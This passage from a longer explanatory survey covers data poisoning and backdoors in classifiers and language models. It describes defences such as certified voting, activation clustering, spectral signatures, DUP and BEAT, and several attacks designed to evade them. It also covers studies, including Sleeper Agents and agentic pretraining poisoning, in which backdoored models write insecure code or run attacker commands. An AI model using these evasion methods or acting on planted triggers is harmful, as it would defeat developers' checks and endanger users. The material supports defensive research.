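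Suppose 49 classifiers vote on a review, 35 for "negative" and 14 for "positive". If an attacker corrupts ten parts and turns all ten votes, the result is 25 to 24 and the answer is still "negative". Turning an eleventh would reverse it. In general, poison in $k$ parts can't change the answer if

$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the votes for the two leading answers. The guarantee assumes the worst, that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a classifier. It also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), as long as the trigger wouldn't fool the classifiers without any poisoned training data.

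Partition voting is limited because each classifier learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added training images for handwritten digits, which are easy to learn, but against only nine for CIFAR-10. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that no defence can do much better. If the conjecture is true, the amount of poison that any method can tolerate depends on how few examples a learner needs, and partition voting with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the limit.

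A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would take at least 501 models, even if they all agreed. Generated text is also a problem because each token depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can alter everything that follows. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on one token at a time or on whole phrases. Phrase voting is faster, but slightly different wordings split the vote. Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish a guarantee that the text won't change at all from a guarantee that poison can't produce a particular harmful text. The second is easier to give because most changes of wording are harmless.

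In their largest test, they split 50,000 examples of an agent choosing software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to cause a different tool call. But the models chose the right tool only 67% of the time, and the guarantee also applies to wrong choices. Answering a request took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all 500 models in parallel would restore the speed but would require hundreds of times the hardware.

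The guarantees for longer text were much weaker. With 20 models trained on preference data and combined by simple voting, the guarantee against one poisoned example covered roughly the first six tokens of an answer on average. Against nine poisoned examples, it covered less than one token.

In practice, voting can work much better than the guarantee implies. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a preference dataset, far more than a vote of 20 models could provably withstand. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the 20 voting together. Each of the 20 trained on about the same share of poisoned data as the single model but only a twentieth as many poisoned examples, which may partly explain the difference.

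These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. The 500 tool-using models all started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining could be present in all of them and determine the outcome of every vote. Covering pretraining would mean pretraining hundreds of models, each on a small fraction of the corpus, and running them all to answer every question.

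## Backdoors adapted to a known defence

Poison that reads like clean text can still leave traces inside a model. Some detectors therefore train a model on the suspect data and compare its internal representations of the training examples. These detectors catch many early backdoors, but researchers have since designed backdoors to evade them.

### How poisoned examples stand out

The shop's classifier labels a glowing review "positive" because of words like "delightful", and a scathing review of the Brindlewick kettle "positive" because of the kettle's name. Its internal representations of the two reviews should therefore differ, even though the label is the same. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used this difference to build a detector that needs no trusted data, described in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*.

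Activation clustering starts by training a network on the suspect data. For each training example, the defender records the output of the network's last hidden layer and compresses it to a few numbers. The k-means algorithm then splits the examples with each label into two groups. It always returns two groups, even for clean data, so the defender must decide whether either is poison. In the researchers' tests, clean classes split into roughly equal halves, while in poisoned classes the poison almost always ended up in a small group of its own. The defender can also retrain the network without the suspicious group and see how the new network labels that group. If the new network classifies "speed-limit signs" as stop signs, their original labels were probably false.

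The team also tried a text classifier, adding a signature to some positive film reviews and labelling them "negative". The representations of the reviews labelled "negative" then formed two distinct groups, while those of the untouched "positive" reviews did not.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead of assigning it to a group. For the examples with one label, let $r_i$ be the representation of example $i$, $\bar r$ the average, and $v$ the direction in which the representations vary most. The score is the squared projection on that direction:

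$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender estimates the maximum number of poisoned examples, removes the highest-scoring examples from each class, up to 1.5 times that number, and retrains the model.

Suppose the shop has ten reviews labelled "positive", two of them poisoned, and the classifier represents each review by two numbers. The first measures praise and the second measures how strongly the text suggests the Brindlewick. With invented figures, the average is $(5.8, 2.6)$ and the main direction is $(-0.6, 0.8)$:

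| Reviews | Representation | Position along the main direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest | (8, 1) | −2.6 | 6.76 |
| Two honest | (6, 1) | −1.4 | 1.96 |
| Two honest | (7, 2) | −1.2 | 1.44 |
| Two honest | (7, 0) | −2.8 | 7.84 |
| Two poisoned | (1, 9) | 8.0 | 64.00 |

Removing the three highest-scoring reviews deletes both poisoned reviews and one honest one. The eight honest reviews vary equally in every direction, so the poisoned ones create the main direction of variation.

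Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates nearly all the poison from nearly all the clean data if

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where the $\mu$ are the average representations of the two groups, $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class. In the example, the left side is 100 and the right side is 15. The condition becomes much harder to meet as poison becomes rarer. When 5% of a class is poisoned, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart, and at 0.01% they must be about 245 apart. Detection can still succeed when the condition fails, but without a guarantee.

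In experiments, they added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In the least successful of their main tests, filtering left 57 of 250 poisoned images in the data, but retraining still cut the attack's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. This was close to the 1.2% of triggered images that a clean network misclassified in the same way. In most other tests, filtering removed all or nearly all of the poison. The same calculation on raw pixels did not work, because the trigger is a small part of the image and stands out only once a network has learned to rely on it.

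Researchers still use the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models trained on code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) to federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

Both detectors rely on latent separability, so they fail if poisoned and clean examples no longer form distinct groups. Suppose an attacker could move the two poisoned reviews in the table to $(6.4, 1.8)$. Their scores would fall to 0.64, and the two highest scores, 1.00 each, would belong to clean reviews. Removing the three highest-scoring reviews would then catch at most one poisoned review.

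### An attacker who controls training

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, studied an attacker who trains the model and can therefore change its loss function. They added a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell from an image's representation whether the image contains the trigger. The classifier then minimises

$$L_{\text{class}} - \lambda\, L_{\text{disc}}$$

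where $L_{\text{class}}$ is its error on the clean labels and the attacker's labels, $L_{\text{disc}}$ is the discriminator's error, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Training therefore rewards the classifier for giving triggered and clean images similar representations. This need not weaken the backdoor. If a triggered image has the same representation as a normal image from the attacker's chosen class, the last layer will give both the same label.

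They tested two network designs on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, with 5% of the training images poisoned. The ranges cover all four combinations:

| Measure | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Poison removed by spectral signatures | 97.6–99.4% | 31.5–53.1% |
| Attack success after that filtering and retraining | 0.0–1.5% | 89.9–97.3% |
| Attack success after activation clustering and retraining | 0.0–1.9% | 74.3–96.2% |

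The results are less damaging to the detectors than they look, because they depend on the defender using the attacker's model. In this experiment, the defender filtered the data using representations from that model, then trained a new one. A defender who can train a new model could instead train one on the unfiltered data first and use its representations for filtering. The poisoned images were the same in both columns, so this defender would get the results for the ordinary backdoor.

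### An attacker who only supplies data

An attacker who supplies only data has no influence over the loss function, so the poison itself has to make the representations overlap. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, gave the assumption its name and showed that data alone can break it. (This Qi is not the Qi who led the work on ONION.)

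There are two proposed explanations for why a network's representations of poisoned and clean images normally form separate groups. One is that the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image, so the network learns an unusually strong response to it. The other is that the network can learn the backdoor as a shortcut unrelated to its main task, so training doesn't push it to represent poisoned and clean images alike.

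Their attack addresses both by adding images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. A network that relied on the trigger alone would misclassify these images, so it has to use the rest of the picture too. This weakens the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker puts only faint or partial versions of the trigger in the training images and uses the full version later, which produces a stronger response than anything in the training data. Variation among the partial versions also helps keep the poisoned images from forming one tight group.

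They adapted two kinds of trigger in this way: a picture blended faintly into the whole image and a small patch. Each attack used 150 mislabelled images, 0.3% of CIFAR-10's training set, plus the extra images with correct labels. The table gives the share of mislabelled images that each detector found, with the closest ordinary attack for comparison. SCAn and SPECTRE are later detectors that also assume latent separability.

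| Detector | Blended, ordinary | Blended, adapted | Patch, ordinary | Patch, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% | 13.3% | 98.0% | 10.0% |
| SCAn | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Two of the four detectors had already missed the ordinary blended trigger, so adapting it made a difference only against the other two, spectral signatures and SPECTRE. SPECTRE's failure matters most because it had caught nearly all the poison from the six older attacks in the study. After SPECTRE filtered the data and the model was retrained, the adapted attacks still succeeded 69.0% of the time with the blended trigger and 94.8% with the patch.

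The adapted attacks succeeded less often than the ordinary ones. Without any defence, the success rate fell from 89.0% to 76.5% for the blended attack and from 99.9% to 97.5% for the patch. When Qi and colleagues added more correctly labelled images to the blended attack, SPECTRE's detection rate fell to zero, but the attack's success rate fell to as low as 56.5%. The attacker also has to limit the amount of poison. With 1,000 mislabelled images, the adapted attacks became much easier to detect, because the trigger was common enough for the network to learn a strong response to it despite the correct labels.

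Given the true list of poisoned images, the researchers could still draw a boundary that partly separated them from clean ones, so a better detector might find them. A person could also find the images that teach the payload, because their labels are false.

Researchers had designed poison to evade filters before this work. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked filters that delete unusual training examples. They placed poisoned examples close together, so that each had similar neighbours, and required the poison to pass the filters. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%, while the filters stopped earlier attacks that were not designed to evade them. The attack did not plant a backdoor, so the damage was visible.

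Latent separability can also fail when an attack is not designed to break it. The correctly labelled poison in BITE and the gradient-matched images in *Witches' Brew* both escaped detectors of unusual representations.

### Adaptive tests on language models

Two recent defences for language models examine inputs while the model is in use, and the teams that developed them tested them against attackers who knew how the defences worked. Both teams measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random triggered input a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%.

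*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) flags inputs using both the distance between an input's representation and those of known clean text, and a spectral measure of how the representation changes from layer to layer. It then fine-tunes the model to unlearn its response to the flagged inputs. DUP's average AUROC was 98.1% across three classification datasets, four attacks and four models with up to 3 billion parameters.

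To test DUP against an adaptive attack, the team trained BERT to give poisoned film reviews representations close to those of clean ones at every layer, much as Tan and Shokri had done with images. DUP still worked fairly well. The attack success rate after repair rose from 1.6% to 3.5% when the trigger was rare words, from 5.8% to 12.3% when it was a biblical style, and from 5.5% to 8.4% when it was a sentence structure. It fell from 0.2% to zero when the trigger was a fixed sentence.

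This evidence is encouraging but limited. Hu and colleagues do not report how well DUP detected the adapted inputs, or how often the adapted attacks succeeded before the repair, so a weaker attack could explain part of the result. They attribute DUP's resilience to the spectral signal, but in ordinary tests on BERT that signal raised AUROC by at most about one percentage point, and they did not measure its contribution under the adaptive attack. They also borrowed the attack from earlier work on images and tried only one setting, so a more persistent attacker might have done better.

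*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAT, a defence against backdoors that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. BEAT needs no access to the model's weights or representations. The defender keeps a harmful request, the probe, that the model reliably refuses. When a user sends a message, the defender appends it to the probe and samples the first ten words of several answers. The model still refuses if the message is ordinary, but a trigger turns off its refusals in general, so it starts to answer the probe as well. To detect this, BEAT measures how much the message changes the model's answers to the probe.

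BEAT's average AUROC was at least 99.6%, and it detected every triggered message at a false positive rate of 5%. The next table shows the results after the team adapted the attack to BEAT. All the tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

| Adaptation | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| Harmful answer split over several turns | 99.9% |
| Trigger works only for some harmful requests | 99.7% |
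| Sentence structure as the trigger | 93.7% |
| Message tells the model to begin with a refusal | 88.6% |
| Model learns to refuse briefly before complying | 47.4% |
| Model learns to keep refusing the defender's probe | 42.6% |

Like the attack by Qi and colleagues, the last attack adds training examples that contain the trigger but show the model behaving correctly. The attacker doesn't need to control the loss function but has to know the probe.

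In another test, the attacker changed the loss function to penalise any difference between the backdoored model's answers to poisoned inputs and a clean model's answers. A small penalty left BEAT's AUROC at 99.7% and the attack's success rate at 60%. The largest penalty reduced AUROC to 80.0%, but the attack then succeeded only 15% of the time. This trade-off is hard to avoid because the attack's purpose is to make the model answer differently from a clean one.

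### Can the probe stay secret?

Yi and colleagues argue that the attack on a known probe is unrealistic because the number of possible probes is practically infinite, and a defender can keep the probe secret and keep changing it.

It is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the detector's design but not the probe. Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works but not the key, and a probe, like a key, is easier to replace than the design. The attacker also has to train the backdoor before the defender chooses a probe. Changing the probe reduces accuracy only slightly, since even the least reliably refused of the ten candidates tested gave an AUROC of at least 98.5%.

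A secret probe protects a model only if an attacker cannot guess it, and the researchers drew their ten candidate probes from a public collection of harmful requests. They tested an attacker who knew the exact probe and attackers who did not account for it, but none with partial knowledge, such as one who knew only what kind of request the defender would use. Their results therefore don't show how much protection a secret probe gives. The defender also sends the probe to the model with every check, so it stays secret only if the model's publisher cannot read those messages. In their scenario, the publisher is the attacker, although a separate cloud company may run the model.

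Secrecy would not have helped against the model that refuses briefly before complying. That attack exploited BEAT's published design, which samples only ten words. When the team extended the sample to 50 words, AUROC recovered from 47.4% to 96.1%.

### Why the later mover has the advantage

The contest so far looks like this:

| Defence | Assumption | What broke it | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
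| Filters for unusual examples | Poison lies far from clean data | Poison placed close together, by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang | Visible loss of accuracy |
| ONION | The trigger does not fit its sentence | Sentence structure as the trigger | Success on film reviews of 98.2% instead of 100% |
| Spectral signatures and activation clustering | Latent separability | Training for overlap, by Tan and Shokri | Control of training, and a defender who relies on the attacker's model |
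| SPECTRE | Latent separability | Correct labels on some triggered images, by Qi and colleagues | Success of 76.5% instead of 89.0% (blended) or 97.5% instead of 99.9% (patch), and extra images |
| DUP | Triggered inputs have unusual representations or changes between layers | Nothing in one limited test | Not measured |
| BEAT, any probe | The trigger stops refusals in general | Continued refusal of the known probe | Knowledge of the probe |
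| BEAT, ten-word sample | Compliance shows at the start of an answer | A brief refusal before compliance | Failure once the defender reads 50 words |

In each case, the defence reduces the data or the model's behaviour to a score $s$ and raises an alarm above some threshold $\tau$. An attacker who knows both can look for poison $P$ that solves

$$\max_P \; \text{ASR}(P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(P) \le \tau$$

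Having to evade a known defence can't make the best possible attack more successful, and often makes it less so. But the attack only has to evade the defences the attacker knew about, so a later defender can measure something else. The blended trigger, which dates from 2017, got past activation clustering, but SPECTRE, published in 2021, caught 96.4% of its poison. A year later, Qi and colleagues took SPECTRE into account and cut the share caught to 6.9%.

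An attacker who poisons data often has to move first. A poisoned web page stays in an archive as it was when the crawler copied it, so a developer can filter the archive years later with detectors that didn't exist when the attacker wrote the page. A published checkpoint can't change in response to new tests either. But if a developer keeps using a published filter, the attacker has the advantage, because they can design new poisoned data to evade it.

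Moving after the attacker helps a defender only if they know that something needs to change. Yi and colleagues lengthened BEAT's sample because they had built the attack and could watch detection fail. A company using BEAT would see no alarms, just as if nobody were attacking, so it would have to keep testing its defence with its own backdoors. If it discovered poison after training a model, it would also have to retrain or repair the model, and users might already have encountered the backdoor.

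### What a fair test requires

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers should test any defence against attackers who tailor their methods to it and have plenty of computing power. For backdoors, the tester also has to say what the attacker controls, because a defence that fails against someone who can rewrite the loss function may still be useful against someone who can only post web pages.

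A detection rate also means little without the attack's success rate. The attack that reduced BEAT's AUROC from 99.7% to 80.0% also became less effective, and its success rate fell by three quarters. The DUP test reports the attack's success rate after repair but not before.

The comparison should also include false alarms. When Yi and colleagues set BEAT's threshold using only clean messages, as a real defender would have to, it caught 99% or 100% of triggered messages and wrongly flagged between 5% and 8% of harmless ones. At that rate, BEAT would raise at least 50,000 false alarms a day for a chatbot that receives a million harmless messages daily.

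## Whether backdoors survive later training

A developer who can't find poison in the data may hope that later training will remove its effects. Developers post-train a pretrained model to turn it into a chatbot or agent, and companies that download a model often fine-tune it again on their own data. If the later data is clean, it might overwrite a backdoor nobody knows about.

### Why clean training may leave a backdoor alone

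In the simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word, a review that doesn't mention the Brindlewick gives no gradient for the trigger's weight, so training on it leaves that weight unchanged. The shop could train on any number of such reviews, all honest, without weakening the backdoor.

In a language model, clean and triggered inputs share most of their weights, so clean training does disturb a backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe the effect of one clean step with the same approximation that underlies gradient matching. Let $L_b$ be the loss on triggered inputs paired with the payload, which is low when the backdoor is strong. If $g_b$ is the gradient of that loss and $g_c$ is the gradient of the clean data, then

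$$L_b(\theta - \eta\, g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\; g_b \cdot g_c$$

The clean step weakens the backdoor when the dot product is negative and strengthens it when the product is positive. The product is often close to zero, because the loss on examples without the trigger depends little on what the model does when the trigger appears. It also shrinks as the model fits the clean data better, because the clean gradient becomes small.

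Small increases in $L_b$ can add up over many clean training steps. Suppose a model is almost certain to produce the payload when the trigger is present, and each clean step raises $L_b$ by 0.001. After 3,000 steps, $L_b$ has risen by 3, and the payload's probability has fallen to $e^{-3}$, or about 5%.

Zhan and colleagues saw a decline of roughly this size. They gave three open coding models a backdoor that made an agent run an attacker's command, then trained the models on clean data as an unsuspecting developer would. At first, the attack succeeded on all 100 triggered test inputs. After 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, it succeeded on 8 of them in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 7 in the 30-billion-parameter model. In an earlier experiment that split the data differently, the two smaller models kept success rates of 49% and 40%, so the figures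 depend heavily on the set-up.

Subsequent reinforcement learning barely changed the rates, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%. One likely reason is that the agent doesn't produce the payload on clean tasks, so there is nothing to penalise. This stage also ran for only 150 steps, at a hundredth of the fine-tuning learning rate.

More fine-tuning on the same examples also had little effect. Another 3,100 steps lowered the success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model only from 20% to 17%. From about that point, 3,100 steps on new examples lowered it to 2%. This fits the formula, because a model gets only small gradients from data it has nearly memorised. But the new examples were records of failed attempts at tasks, while the old ones were all successes, so novelty may not fully explain the difference.

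An attacker who controls the released model can also make the backdoor more likely to survive later training. One method for doing this raised the backdoor's final success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 76%. However, planting the original backdoor had already reduced the number of software tasks the largest model solved from 101 of 300 to 20, a drop that anyone comparing it with the clean model would have noticed.

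The formula covers a single training step, and its prediction can be wrong over a longer run. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found a cosine of 0.20 between the gradients of an ordinary backdoor and those of clean examples of the same task. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean training, although a positive cosine suggests that such training should reinforce it. They measured the gradients at the output of the last layer rather than over all the weights, which may explain the mismatch. They also note that training on a new subject can change the representations a backdoor depends on, even if nothing in the new data opposes the payload.

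### Training that erases a backdoor

Enough clean training can remove a simple backdoor. In one fine-tuning experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, all the poisoned examples came first, and training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. In a half-trained Pythia model, backdoors that all started with success rates near 100% faded slowly, at speeds that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the training batches.

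Training removes a backdoor much faster when it opposes the payload itself, even if the trigger never appears. To imitate safety training against the backdoor that switches from English to German, the team fine-tuned models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero. Developers can do this only for payloads they anticipate. Safety training includes many harmful requests, but it is unlikely to include examples that discourage praise for a particular brand of kettle.

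Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a way to remove a backdoor when the developer knows neither its trigger nor its payload. The developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that the unknown backdoor will disappear as well. In 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion parameters, planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the old trigger began to set off the new payload. Training away the second backdoor then removed most of what remained of the first, and the original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

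In one model that Huang and colleagues examined, the intermediate layers still showed signs of detecting the old trigger, although the agent no longer acted on it. They drew the hidden and known triggers from the same short list of places, network addresses, languages and writing styles. When both triggers were of the same type, the original backdoor never survived intact. A real attacker's trigger might have little in common with the developer's, so the method could work less well in practice.

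### Sleeper Agents and the first pretraining tests

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), the best-known study of whether backdoors survive later training, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in Anthropic's own Claude models. One backdoor made the model insert security flaws into code, and another made it express hatred of the user. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. They also survived adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. As Huang and colleagues recount, this training may have taught the models to recognise the trigger more accurately without removing the behaviour.

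These developers planted the backdoors themselves, after pretraining, with a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues questioned whether a real attacker would have that access, and put the poison in the pretraining data instead. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

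Three of the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested survived post-training. With the trigger present, some post-trained models produced gibberish for every prompt, and this attack still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poison. A second trigger made models repeat the text of their prompt, which could expose a company's private instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, this trigger revealed more of the prompt than a hand-written request did. The third attack had no trigger and made models favour certain products and false facts. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with a clean model. This test is lenient, but the gibberish attack would have passed a much stricter one.

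The fourth attack, a trigger for complying with harmful requests, produced no consistent increase in unsafe answers. Safety training directly opposes this behaviour. The backdoor may also have been weak to begin with because, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a pretrained model tends to continue a harmful request with harmful text anyway. If a model already predicts the poisoned answers, training on them teaches it little about the trigger. The trigger did have some effect, since the models often produced incoherent text when it appeared.

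### A pretraining backdoor in an agent

The payloads in these pretraining experiments were types of text output. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent run an attacker-chosen command on the user's machine. The team trained models of three sizes from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, an open model family. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison (about half a million documents). The team then used unpoisoned post-training to turn the models into command-line agents, which carry out requests by typing commands into a terminal. This post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, DPO on safety data, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks.

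One trigger was a rare string, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request from someone who works there. The team gave each agent about 1,000 test requests, sampled 32 answers to each, and counted a request as a success if at least one answer contained the command. The table also gives the share of single answers that contained it. All figures are averages over three training runs, after all post-training:

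| Model size (parameters) | File path, at least one hit in 32 | File path, single answer | Rare string, at least one hit in 32 | Rare string, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting any hit in 32 makes a rare event look common. If each answer independently has a probability $p$ of containing the command, the chance of at least one hit is

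$$1 - (1-p)^{32}$$

which is already 48% for $p = 0.02$. For the rare string in the largest model, a single-answer rate of 1.8% would give 44%, but the measured figure is only 10.5%. The hits must therefore cluster on certain requests. About nine requests in ten produced no hit in 32 tries, while the rest produced one in about every six answers.

The team chose the measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times, across many users. But those users would make different requests, and the test repeats the same request 32 times. Across 32 different requests, the chance of at least one hit would be closer to 44%. The reported 10.5% therefore understates the risk to a large group of users and overstates the risk to a user who makes a single request.

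The success rate also varied between models that differed only in their random seed. With the file-path trigger, the rate over 32 answers ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% at 1.7 billion parameters, but only from 87.9% to 96.7% at 4 billion. With the rare string, it ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% in the largest model.

The backdoor was hard to notice without the trigger. After pretraining, poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on standard benchmarks. After post-training, at most 0.06% of the poisoned agents' answers contained the command in tests without the trigger. Clean models never produced it. The file-path trigger worked as well on new paths as on those in the poisoned data. This is a much narrower kind of generalisation than in inductive backdoors, where the model infers the trigger from what it already knows.

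The test requests may partly explain the gap between the two triggers. Requests with the file path asked the agent to set something up, and the attacker's command is a fairly natural response to such a request. The rare string was paired with unrelated tasks, such as listing files, and the team had removed any that involved downloading or installing software. The clean tests also included no set-up requests with other file paths, so the trigger may be broader than the team intended.

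Post-training made this backdoor usable. In the largest model, the success rate for the file path was 30.2% after pretraining, when the model hadn't yet learned the format of a user conversation. It rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO and reinforcement learning barely changed it. The team recommends limiting what an agent can do on a machine, checking commands before they run, and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These measures don't depend on knowing the trigger, and a developer can't remove ordinary file paths from users' requests.

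The 250 documents that were enough to make models produce gibberish are probably too few to make them produce the command. With 250 documents, none of the post-trained agents ever produced it, across five combinations of model size and trigger. With 2,500, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the largest model produced it in 0.07% of single answers to requests containing the rare string, and at least once for 1.4% of those requests.

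### Rules and demonstrations

The results above come from documents that read like ordinary technical writing and state the rule connecting the trigger to the command. The team also tried demonstrations, which are sample conversations where the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Earlier work, including that of Zhang and colleagues, usually used demonstrations, but here they did much worse than stated rules. In the largest model, the success rate over 32 answers for the file path was 3.2% with demonstrations and 92.7% with stated rules. For the rare string, the rates were zero and 10.5%.

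The team suggests that an agent learns a pattern of response from demonstrations, and clean conversations can overwrite that pattern, while it learns stated rules more like facts. Clean post-training teaches the agent how to use a terminal but contains nothing that contradicts those rules.

The measurements only partly support this explanation. Agents that had seen demonstrations already scored almost zero after pretraining, so clean training had little to wear down. The demonstrations may never have carried over to the agent's conversation format, which differed from all the formats in the poison. DPO and reinforcement learning did not erase what little effect there was. The gibberish attack showed that demonstrations can also last when the payload is simpler. A developer's filter for fake conversations would miss the more effective kind of poison.

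### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, success rose with model size for both triggers. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for planted preferences between companies, with the largest models keeping the smallest share after fine-tuning. Other studies don't settle the matter:

| Study | Where the poison entered | Later training | Larger models |
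|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, adversarial training | Kept more |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Fine-tuning, DPO | Revealed more of their prompts, with no clear pattern for other attacks |
| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Kept less |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | No trend |
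| *Agentic Backdoors* | Pretraining | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | Ran the command more often |

Unlike the experiments in *Agentic Backdoors*, those by Graf and colleagues used poison with no trigger and compared the probabilities of sentences instead of testing what a model did. Most of their models were also smaller than any of the agents. They gave larger models more data, so at any given poison rate the amount of poison grew with model size, whereas the agents all trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

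The most important difference may be that Graf and colleagues could measure the poison's effect before fine-tuning. At the highest poison rate, the effect was about 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size, so the smaller effect in larger models after fine-tuning must mean they lost more of it. The agents' success rates before fine-tuning are a poor guide to how well they had learned the backdoor, because the models could not yet follow the conversation format. Larger agents may have kept more of the backdoor, or they may have learned it better to begin with. Larger models may both learn more from the same poison and lose a larger share of it later.

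In *Agentic Backdoors*, the trend with model size is less regular than the main results suggest. The team trained some models on corpora scaled to their size, with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string as the trigger. The success rate over 32 answers was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and the main experiments show how much runs can vary. The team expects frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as its own, but the largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 7 billion parameters.

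## Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, and fine-tuning the model on clean data may leave a backdoor in place. They can test the model, but they don't know which input would activate a backdoor or what the model would then do.

Trying every possible trigger is practical only if the trigger is very short. At 1,000 tests a second, a program could try each token in a vocabulary of 50,000 in under a minute, but trying every sequence of three tokens would take about 4,000 years. A search for single strings could also miss other kinds of trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions backdoors that respond to several short strings scattered through a conversation, or to the model being fine-tuned.

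However, the defender doesn't always need the exact trigger. In tests reported in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the original trigger also made backdoored models give harmful answers.

### Recovering the trigger from the model's memory

Language models memorise some of their training data, which can include the poisoned examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft used this to build a backdoor scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It needs only the model's files, so it can be run without knowing the trigger or the payload.

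The scanner first gives the model the markers that normally come just before a user's message, with no message after them, and samples 510 continuations. Backdoored models often write out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. In 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the training examples that the copies produced most often all contained the trigger.

Next, the scanner collects strings that recur in this output and cuts them into candidate triggers. It puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary questions and computes a score, averaged over the questions:

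$$L(x) = \gamma\,A(x) + \delta\,H(x) + \zeta\,D(x)$$

Here $A$ measures how much the model attends to the candidate while processing the question, $H$ is mainly its uncertainty about the next token, and $D$ is high if the model's normal answer is still likely. The constants weight the terms. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the question and then switches to the payload. Finally, the scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on more questions and checks whether the answers change.

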